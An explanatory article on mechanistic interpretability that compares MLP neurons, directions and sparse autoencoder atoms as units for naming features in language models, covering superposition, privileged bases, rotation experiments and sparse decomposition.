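# Neurons and sparse autoencoder atoms as units for naming features in language models

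## What are the competing ways to name a feature?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its intermediate work consists of long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what those numbers represent and how the model computes with them. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a quotation mark still being open. To say which features a model has, a researcher first picks some part of the numbers as the unit that carries a feature and then names it. Researchers have tried several units and disagree about which one should be called a feature.

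The word "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, considers three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be a property that humans understand, but that would exclude a chemical regularity that only a protein-folding model had found. Or it could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The paper was written with the third definition in mind and admits that it is slightly circular. That definition also assumes that large enough networks converge on the same features. Many papers use "feature" both for the property and for the unit that carries it, which causes confusion when someone asks whether a given unit carries a given property. Here it means only the property.

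### Where the numbers are

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the running vector as the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its result to what is already there, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have put out. If $r^{(i)}$ is the stream after layer $i$, then

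$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, which moves information between token positions, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

In the simplest design, the MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a vector about four times as wide as the stream. It then passes each entry separately through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The resulting vector is the MLP's hidden layer. A second matrix, the down-projection, brings it back to the width of the stream. An activation vector is any of these vectors, at any site in the model, for a given token. If it has $d$ entries, it is a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space, and most discussion of units is about the geometry of that space.

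### Four candidate units

The oldest candidate is a single coordinate of an activation vector. A *neuron* is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, read after the nonlinearity. More loosely, researchers treat any single coordinate of any activation vector as a unit, called a *neuron-like axis*. These units are already part of the model, so researchers don't have to search for them and can record or silence each one by its index.

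A *direction* is any vector in activation space, whether or not it lies along an axis. The dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how much of a direction an activation contains. The classic evidence that directions can represent features comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if features present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ show up as the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \ldots$, with one direction $W_i$ per feature. Only this sum has to be linear, and the computation that decides whether a text is French can be arbitrarily complicated. There are infinitely many directions, and the simple way to find a good one (subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", and call the difference gender) works only for features that somebody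 has already thought of.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, removes that requirement. It is a separate, small network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In Anthropic's first large demonstration, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, wrote the reconstruction as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Each $d_i$ is a *dictionary atom*, the direction that the SAE adds to its reconstruction for entry $i$, and $b$ is a constant offset. The number $f_i(x)$ is the *latent*. The SAE's encoder computes it for each input, and it is zero for most entries on most inputs. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons.

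Each atom is paired with a latent, and papers often don't distinguish the two. The atom is a fixed direction, while the latent is a value that the encoder computes using its own weights. So "this latent is active" and "this atom's direction is present in the activation" are separate claims, and a name can fit one better than the other. A researcher might call a latent "Hebrew text" because it activates on Hebrew inputs, then find that adding its atom to the activations makes the model do something else. Bricken and colleagues asked for both kinds of evidence and for them to agree.

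### Two different things called a neuron

A good part of the apparent disagreement over neurons comes from the use of one word for two objects.

Every block that takes input from or adds to the residual stream does so through a matrix. One could therefore rotate the whole stream and build the compensating rotation into those matrices. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this would change the number in every coordinate but not the model's behaviour, although normalisation steps complicate this slightly. Coordinate 17 of the stream, for example, is therefore by design no more special than any other direction.

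This trick does not work in the MLP's hidden layer, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$, and a 45-degree rotation then gives $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order changes the result, the choice of axes matters. Coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way form a *privileged basis*, and the 2022 *Toy Models* paper reserves the word "neuron" for them. A privileged basis gives training a reason to align features with the axes, but does not guarantee that it will.

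The rotation argument does not fully describe trained models. Tim Dettmers had noticed that certain residual coordinates in large transformers carry values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream, they found 20 to 60 outlier coordinates in a typical layer. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. Those models performed essentially as well as the ordinary one, and the heavy tails disappeared from the stream. The alignment with particular coordinates is therefore a by-product of training that the model does not need. They thought the most likely cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately,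 but they did not establish this. Caples and Neuhaus examined the same explanation in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. Rotating a network's parameters before training and rotating them back afterwards does not change the model that plain gradient descent produces, but it does change the one that Adam produces.

These extreme coordinates can be a by-product and still have a function. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) presents evidence that they generally work as a specialised module for predicting frequent tokens. So some residual coordinates do have a role that one can name, but this evidence covers only a few dozen of them and doesn't justify assigning meanings to the other twelve hundred.

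The double usage affects results. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "neuron basis" for MLP hidden activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, but keep the four separate in their experiments. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of units and connections that account for a model's behaviour on a task. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the task was subject-verb agreement. Circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. Earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs had used the outputs, the vector after the down-projection, whose axes are not privileged. So one group can report that neurons are very poor units and another that they are fairly good ones, and both can be right about the vectors they measured.

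### Three features in a plane

A model can represent more features than it has axes, so naming each feature can require more units than axes. Suppose a model represents three features in a two-dimensional activation space, as arrows of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees: French text at $(1, 0)$, computer code at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and recipes at $(-0.5, -0.87)$.

The first axis reads 1 for French, −0.5 for code and −0.5 for recipes, so it cannot distinguish code from recipes. The second axis reads 0, 0.87 and −0.87, so it separates code from recipes but misses French. The two axes together hold all the information, since the pair of numbers fixes the point, but neither axis alone deserves a name. Rotating the picture does not help, because no rotation can give three features their own axes when there are only two. After a 30-degree rotation, for example, the first axis separates French from code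 but misses recipes.

Now take the three arrows themselves as atoms, compute the dot product with each, and set negative results to zero:

| Text | Activation | Dot products (French, code, recipe) | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Recipe | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| French recipe | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5, −1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 |
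| All three at once | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

For texts with one feature, the three atoms give a perfect answer. A French recipe registers at half strength both as French and as a recipe, because the two arrows partly cancel. A text with all three features produces the zero vector, just like a text with none. The scheme works only when the features are *sparse*, meaning they seldom occur together. The example also assumes the three atoms are known, whereas an SAE has to find them from the activations alone.

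The first axis here is *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features. A *monosemantic* unit responds to one. *Superposition* is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, using directions that are not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that compress a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and rebuild it as $\text{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$, and triangles were among the shapes that training produced. (In the example above, $W^TW$ has 1 on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else, and the ReLU removes the −0.5s.) With five features in two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in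 opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more features, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues considered it very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

Real neurons do look polysemantic, although a ReLU neuron can't output −0.5 as the first axis above does. One neuron in the small model studied by Bricken and colleagues responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron doesn't show that the layer is in superposition, as the title of the online essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* indicates. Two features at 45 and 135 degrees in a plane are perpendicular, so they fit without superposition, yet each axis responds to both. The same essay notes that Szegedy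 and colleagues found in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons.

Bricken and colleagues found another, less obvious reason for a neuron to respond to more than one feature. In a simple example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise gives three tokens equal probability, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two of the features, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train models without superposition in the hope of getting neurons that each respond to one feature. This result helped persuade them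 to train SAEs on ordinary models instead.

### What each unit takes for granted

If a researcher names entry 2,041 of a dictionary "French text", the name is useful to the extent that it also applies elsewhere. *Global shareability* is the assumption that a unit stands for the same feature wherever it is used, and it covers four scopes. Across *contexts*, the entry should mean French in a contract as much as in a chat about football. Across *dictionaries*, a second SAE trained on the same activations, with a different random initialization or more entries, should also contain it. Across *layers*, the same unit should carry the same feature in later layers. Across *models*, another network should have a counterpart.

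Success at one scope is weak evidence for the others. In its plain-language summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic described the learned features as largely universal between different models, a claim about the last scope. Anthropic also wrote there that changing the dictionary size changes the resolution at which one sees the model. If it also changes which units exist, the claim about dictionaries needs a separate argument.

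| Unit | Fixed by construction | Left as an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | Its index, its weights and its place in a privileged basis | That its activity has one meaning, and that other layers or models have a counterpart |
| Residual-stream coordinate | Its index, which is the same at every layer | That this axis is special at all, and that it keeps one meaning from layer to layer |
| Direction | The vector, once someone has chosen it | That the feature lies along one vector, and that the vector still tracks it beyond the examples used to find it |
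| Dictionary atom | One vector for the whole layer, in all contexts, within one dictionary | That it stands for one feature in all those contexts, and that it returns when the SAE is retrained or enlarged |
| Latent | The encoder's rule for computing a number from an activation | That the number is above zero whenever the feature is present, and only then |

A neuron keeps the same index for as long as the model exists, but its meaning is in doubt. An atom's meaning is also in doubt, and the atom itself may not reappear if the sparse autoencoder is trained again.

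In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (2026), Hossein Javidnia of Dublin City University objected that interpretability research often assumes a single dictionary can explain a layer uniformly across contexts. A follow-up, *Semantic Sections* (2026), extended the objection to a line of work running from Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017 to Bricken and colleagues in 2023. Javidnia argued that all of this work treats a feature as one global object, whether a direction, an atom, a latent or a neuron-like axis, which a researcher can identify once, name once and track everywhere. Javidnia would replace that object with a family of local vectors, one for each cluster of contexts.

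The charge seems fair on contexts. Bricken and colleagues did fit one dictionary to all of a layer's activations. The 2022 *Toy Models* paper treats it as the most important property that a feature's meaning does not depend on the values of other features, which is close to independence from context. In its summary, Anthropic criticizes neurons because their activation can mean different things in different contexts, and presents dictionary features as the remedy.

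The charge is harder to sustain on the other scopes. Bricken and colleagues compared features between models empirically, and they declined to say whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Javidnia, in turn, does not claim that global features are never useful. The evidence should be tested against the charge separately for each scope. If a retrained dictionary fails to reproduce many of its atoms, that is a problem for anyone who wants to name atoms, but it could happen even if every atom had a stable meaning within its own dictionary. Javidnia's case requires evidence that local meanings shift from one kind of text to another in ways that no single vector can represent.

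## When can a single neuron be given a name?

The name "French text" fits a neuron only if the neuron is active when the text is French and inactive otherwise. The first condition is easy to check by running some French through the model. The second is harder to check because it covers all other text. Researchers have usually named a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for a common theme. But a theme among the top twenty inputs doesn't show which inputs activate the neuron more weakly, and several disagreements about neurons are about these weaker activations.

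### Are the axes special?

The early work was on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into categories. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned the focus on single units. Write $\phi(x)$ for a layer's activation vector on image $x$. The usual procedure for unit $i$ is to find the images with the largest $\langle \phi(x), e_i\rangle$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the dot product equals coordinate $i$ of $\phi(x)$. They ran the same search with a random vector $v$ in place of $e_i$, first on a network that classified handwritten digits and then on AlexNet, which classifies photographs.

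The top images for a unit had something in common, such as a round stroke in the lower half of the digit. The top images for a random direction did too. For one such direction, they were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole, rather than its individual axes, holds the meaningful information. They based this on a few rows of pictures judged by eye, and did not count how many units or directions had a recognisable theme.

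Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled images whose regions carried labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image locations, and marked the region $M$ of each image where it exceeds that level. They then compared $M$ with the region $L$ labelled with a given concept, over the whole dataset:

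$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector if its best concept scored above 0.04, and a layer's score was the number of different concepts that had a detector.

They used this score to test whether the unit axes were more interpretable than other directions. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes and multiplied the activation vector $f(x)$ by a random rotation $Q$. The 256 coordinates of $Qf(x)$ yielded 80% fewer detectors than the original units, whereas they should have yielded about as many if interpretable directions were everywhere. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation destroys no information, because the rest of the network can undo it, as it can a rotation of the residual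 stream.

The journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets and found a drop in interpretability in both. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also retrained one network's upper layers on rotated activations. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without rotation, so the network could work almost equally well with rotated axes.

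Neither study settles why the two groups disagreed, but most of the disagreement probably comes from which images they considered. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, while the IoU score covers the whole dataset. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the top images for a rotated direction made it look like a highly consistent head detector, yet its IoU was lower than that of the best single unit. A random direction can pick out a handful of images with a clear theme and still be a poor detector. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, reports experience that fits both results. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than the axes did.

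The choice of layer may also have contributed. The rotation test used a convolutional layer, whereas Szegedy and colleagues focused mainly on the last layer of features before the output. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that hidden units in the fully connected layers near the output tended to respond to a variety of concepts. Images optimised to activate one of them repeatedly showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. In a layer full of such units, the axes would have less of an advantage over other directions.

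The 80% figure is good evidence that axes beat random directions, but it doesn't show that each unit has one meaning. An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold, because two regions of equal area need to share only about 8% of that area to reach it. Bau and colleagues also kept only the best label for each unit, so a unit that responded to both cats and cars would count as one detector, the same as a unit that responded only to cats. They had people check the labels for the 194 of the layer's 256 units where raters had accepted a human-written description. Raters found 71% of the automatic labels for these units descriptive, compared with 91% of the human-written ones.

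Whether a unit can be named also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, slightly raised accuracy but significantly reduced the number of detectors. They suspected that it lets training rotate the axes more freely. Further training can also change what a unit detects. When they continued training an object-classifying AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units kept their concept, while one unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls.

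### From neurons to directions

*Feature Visualization* mostly covers a different way to find what activates a unit. An optimiser starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to make a chosen unit more active. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so the method tests causation and not just correlation. But it tends to produce a single extreme example. For one unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, the result looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues produced several images at once and penalised them for resembling each other, some had no eyes, and a better name for the unit was something like "fur texture". The photographs that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

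In that case, a better name replaced the wrong one. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e was harder to name. The same procedure produced cats, foxes and cars, and Olah and colleagues concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding a network. They admitted that they had almost no clue how to select meaningful directions instead, or whether any direction is particularly meaningful.

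Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, were more confident. They put forward three claims, all labelled speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study in detail.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Here "feature" means the unit as well as the property. *Zoom In* is sometimes remembered as a defence of the single neuron, and it does say that individual neurons are often the most helpful thing to talk about. But the first claim already allows for other combinations of neurons, and specifically recommends them where neurons respond to unrelated things. (For the third claim they had only anecdotal evidence, and the serious tests came later.)

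Olah and colleagues' best case for naming a neuron was a family of *curve detectors* in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, several of which concern the images that activate them. Images optimised to activate a neuron contain curves. Photographs that activate it strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect curves. Artificial drawings of curves also activate the neurons, whereas straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly. If a photograph of a curve is gradually rotated, one neuron stops responding and the neuron for the next orientation starts.

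The other three arguments concern the weights. The weights into a curve detector are positive along a curve of earlier, cruder curve detectors and small, zero or negative around it, which shows how the neuron detects curves. Later neurons use the curve detectors' outputs to detect shapes such as circles and spirals. When the researchers set all the weights by hand, based on their own understanding of the detectors, the artificial neurons behaved much like the learned ones. This is about the most thorough case ever made for a neuron's name, but the researchers did not rule out that some rare second kind of image also activates the neurons.

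Unit 55 appears again in *Zoom In*, now as a neuron for cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because the optimised images show recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons like this one are hard to name, and they also make the weights between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which researchers can't consider separately.

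### Why training both favours and mixes the axes

The hidden layer's privileged basis can make it useful for a network to place a feature on an axis. Suppose a layer has two neurons and should pass on feature A only to the extent that the evidence for it, $a$, exceeds 0.5, and should treat feature B and its evidence $b$ the same way.

A neuron is easy to name if each feature has its own neuron. For example, two neurons might compute $\text{ReLU}(a - 0.5)$ and $\text{ReLU}(b - 0.5)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the strength of the evidence for features A and B. An input with weak evidence for both features, $a = b = 0.4$, gives $(0, 0)$. An input with strong evidence for B alone, $a = 0$ and $b = 0.8$, gives $(0, 0.3)$.

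Now suppose the features are rotated by 45 degrees, so that the neurons receive $0.71(a+b)$ and $0.71(a-b)$, and the thresholds stay the same. The first input arrives as $(0.57, 0)$ and leaves as $(0.07, 0)$. The second arrives as $(0.57, -0.57)$ and also leaves as $(0.07, 0)$. The layer was supposed to separate these two inputs, but now no later layer can tell them apart. Changing the thresholds would not fix this in general, because the function has to bend at $a = 0.5$ whatever $b$ is, and that requires a neuron whose input depends only on $a$.

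Sharing neurons lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, which works against giving each feature its own neuron. Four neurons can give only four features an axis each, but they form six pairs. Suppose each of six features sets both neurons in its own pair to 1. The next layer can read the feature on neurons 1 and 2 as $\text{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$, and the other features in the same way. When only one feature is present, its own pair gives $2 - 1 = 1$ and every other pair gives zero. The layer now handles six features, and each neuron responds to three of them.

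As with the three arrows in a plane, the scheme fails when features occur together. If the feature on neurons 1 and 2 coincides with the one on neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are on and all six features appear to be present. The harm depends on how often this happens. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a thousand, any given two occur together on one input in a million, and a network may do better by accepting those rare errors than by leaving two features out. This superposition makes every neuron in the example polysemantic. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that the nonlinearity favors aligning features with axes, but that large enough gains from sharing neurons can outweigh this effect. Especially important features might still get neurons of their own.

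*Zoom In* describes a neuron in layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car neuron. The network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. It had already separated cars from dogs before mixing them, so polysemantic neurons don't arise only because a network can't disentangle two features. The mixing works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

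If neurons mix concepts because there are too few neurons, wider layers should contain more neurons that can be named. Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled its last convolutional layer to 768 units, and found many more distinct detectors at similar accuracy. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 units did not significantly increase the number of detectors. They suggested that the network had reached its limit in separating concepts, or that only a limited number of concepts help classify scenes. The fixed list of labels may also limit the count, since a unit that detects an unlisted concept isn't counted.

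### Making neurons nameable by design

Elhage and colleagues tried to tip this contest towards the axes in language models, where they had found polysemantic neurons especially common. They replaced the MLP's usual activation function with a *softmax linear unit*, or SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x * \text{softmax}(x).$$

Softmax turns a vector into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries. Multiplying each entry by its weight leaves a feature on a single neuron almost unchanged, with $(4,0,0,0)$ staying at about $(4,0,0,0)$. A feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from $(1,1,1,1)$ to $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. Large values also suppress small ones, so $(4,1,4,1)$ becomes roughly $(2,0,2,0)$.

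On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable but made the models worse, about as good as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. One would expect this loss if superposition had been helping the models perform. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which rescales each vector to a standard size, after the SoLU. But the rescaling also enlarges the spread-out vectors that SoLU has just shrunk, and the team came to believe that at least part of the recovery came from superposition that persisted in the small activations.

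To measure the gain, evaluators examined 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly, and marked it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest models, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons. The team didn't know why the gain was smaller, but one of their guesses was that neurons in large models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

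The method has the same weakness as the 2013 experiment, because it considers only the strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at high activation would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, particularly in models designed to make large activations easier to interpret. SoLU may therefore have clarified the strong activations that evaluators examine while hiding other features in the weaker ones.

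Some individual neurons passed a stricter check, in which their effect on the output had to support the same name as the text that activates them. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the next-token prediction is close to linear, so its weights show which tokens it makes more likely. One SoLU neuron was active on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words.

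More recently, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to make neurons easier to interpret by changing the model's connections instead of its activation function. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers with most weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to explain.

### Neurons in ordinary language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for nameable neurons in language models not designed to have them. They used *probing*, which trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the text from the model's activations. In their sparse version, the classifier could use at most $k$ neurons, so setting $k = 1$ finds the single neuron that best predicts the property. They ran these probes for over 100 properties on the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion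 parameters.

Gurnee and colleagues found superposition much like the four-neuron example in early layers. They probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose parts mean something different on their own. Many single neurons separated a compound from its parts almost perfectly on the probe's data, but on a wider body of text the same neurons were active for many different unrelated phrases. When the researchers added up three neurons that all responded to "social security", the sum separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Phrases suit superposition because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so the model never has to represent two of them there at once.

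A neuron's top examples can be very misleading. Gurnee and colleagues had found that one of these early neurons was active on many unrelated phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on the "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A name based only on those 20 examples would have left out the many other phrases that activate the neuron.

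Neurons in the middle layers looked easier to name. Gurnee and colleagues expected that features of a whole passage, such as its language, would be important enough to have their own neurons, and they found *context neurons* for French, for the programming language Go and for US patent documents, among others. The Go neuron was active on the word "return", which many programming languages share, only when the surrounding code was Go. When they fixed one of these neurons at zero on every token, the model's prediction loss rose in that neuron's own context and hardly changed elsewhere.

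Removing one French neuron had an effect about 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many neurons. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, it raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, it raised the loss by 0.2%. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but these results suggest that a well-named neuron accounts for much less of a large model's handling of French than of a small one's.

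Larger models may also divide a feature more finely. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. Elhage and colleagues had already seen several apparent cases of this in their SoLU models, such as a neuron for hexadecimal text being replaced in larger models by neurons for particular characters within such text.

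Gurnee and colleagues thought that the context neurons were monosemantic but stressed that this is extremely hard to prove. Proving it for the French neuron would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. Some exceptions were easy to find. The French neuron is also active on French names in non-French text, and many of the code neurons are inactive inside code comments. One can treat these as errors or as signs that the real feature differs slightly from the one the neuron is named after.

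Very rare features are harder to rule out, because random samples and summary statistics are unlikely to reveal them. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, where F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of titles detected. But when the researchers counted the neuron's activations, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which are so rare among randomly chosen tokens that they barely affected the score.

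## How does a sparse autoencoder produce dictionary atoms?

A sparse autoencoder is not tied to the axes, as neurons are, but it relies on an assumption about how a model builds its activation vectors. Suppose there is a large set of directions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, one per feature, and each activation vector adds up a few of them:

$$x \approx \sum_i z_i a_i .$$

The number $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and it is zero for almost every $i$. Researchers can observe only $x$, so the SAE has to estimate both the directions $a_i$, using its atoms $d_i$, and the strengths $z_i$, using its latents $f_i(x)$. For this to work, something must lead models to store features this way, and it must be possible to recover the directions and strengths from $x$.

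### When superposition pays

Elhage and colleagues explained superposition in their toy networks as a balance between two forces. A network reduces its loss by representing one more feature, but if two directions overlap, each feature partly registers as the other. For a network without a nonlinearity, the loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $I_i$ is the feature's importance. The left-hand sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The right-hand sum is the interference, and in a linear network it always makes extra features a bad bargain. A ReLU at the output changes this. If only one feature is active, a negative dot product costs nothing, because the ReLU turns the false negative reading into zero.

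A small calculation shows why sparsity matters when a network has one dimension for two equally important features. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, and when present, its strength is uniform between 0 and 1. The network could give the dimension to one feature and always output the average, $p/2$, for the other. The expected squared error is then $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store the strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions, as $x_1 - x_2$, and read them as $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$. This gives no error unless both features are present, when both readings are too low by the smaller of the two strengths. The expected squared error is then $p^2/3$.

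If both features are always present, sharing is much worse (0.33 against 0.08). If each is present 10% of the time, sharing is about nine times better (0.003 against 0.031). Sharing becomes better when $p$ falls below $4/7$. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of abrupt switch both in trained networks and in their own calculations.

A feature's frequency also affects whether it gets a direction. In a similar toy model, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tended to have longer directions, and that most lengths were close to 1 or 0. When two features always occurred together and dimensions were scarce, the networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes merged them into one direction and discarded the difference between them. No SAE could separate such a pair, because the activations no longer contain the distinction.

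### Undoing the sum

Even when the directions are known, the same vector can be built from them with different strengths. The three arrows in the plane (French at 0 degrees, code at 120 and recipes at 240) add up to zero, so the point $(1,0)$ is one unit of French, but it is also two units of French plus one of code and one of recipes. *The Sparsity Gap* (2010), a mathematical paper on sparse representation, points out that every vector has infinitely many decompositions in any dictionary with more atoms than dimensions. The usual choice is the decomposition with the fewest atoms.

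This choice is unambiguous if the atoms are different enough from one another. For atoms of length 1, the *coherence* $\mu$ is the largest absolute dot product between any two of them. The classical result, as *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) gives it, is that a decomposition into at most $K$ atoms is unique if

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

*Conditions for Unique Reconstruction of Sparse Signals Using Compressive Sensing Methods* (2017) shows where the condition comes from. If two different decompositions gave the same $x$, their difference would be a combination of at most $2K$ atoms that equals zero. In the matrix of dot products among those atoms, each row has a 1 on the diagonal and at most $2K-1$ other entries, whose absolute values add up to at most $(2K-1)\mu$. If $(2K-1)\mu$ is below 1, the diagonal dominates, so the matrix is invertible and the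 atoms cannot cancel.

In the plane, $\mu = 0.5$. That satisfies the condition for $K=1$, which requires a coherence below 1, but not the condition for $K=2$, which requires one below 1/3. This matters for computer code with French comments, which lies at $(1,0) + (-0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87)$. That point is the recipe arrow reversed, so it can be written as "minus one recipe", using one atom instead of two. SAEs avoid this particular problem because their latents cannot be negative, which leaves French plus code as the only answer that uses at most two atoms.

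The SAE still has to compute that answer. The encoder $\text{ReLU}(a_i \cdot x)$ recovers a single feature exactly, as before, but when French and code are both active it outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the reconstruction is half as long as the original vector.

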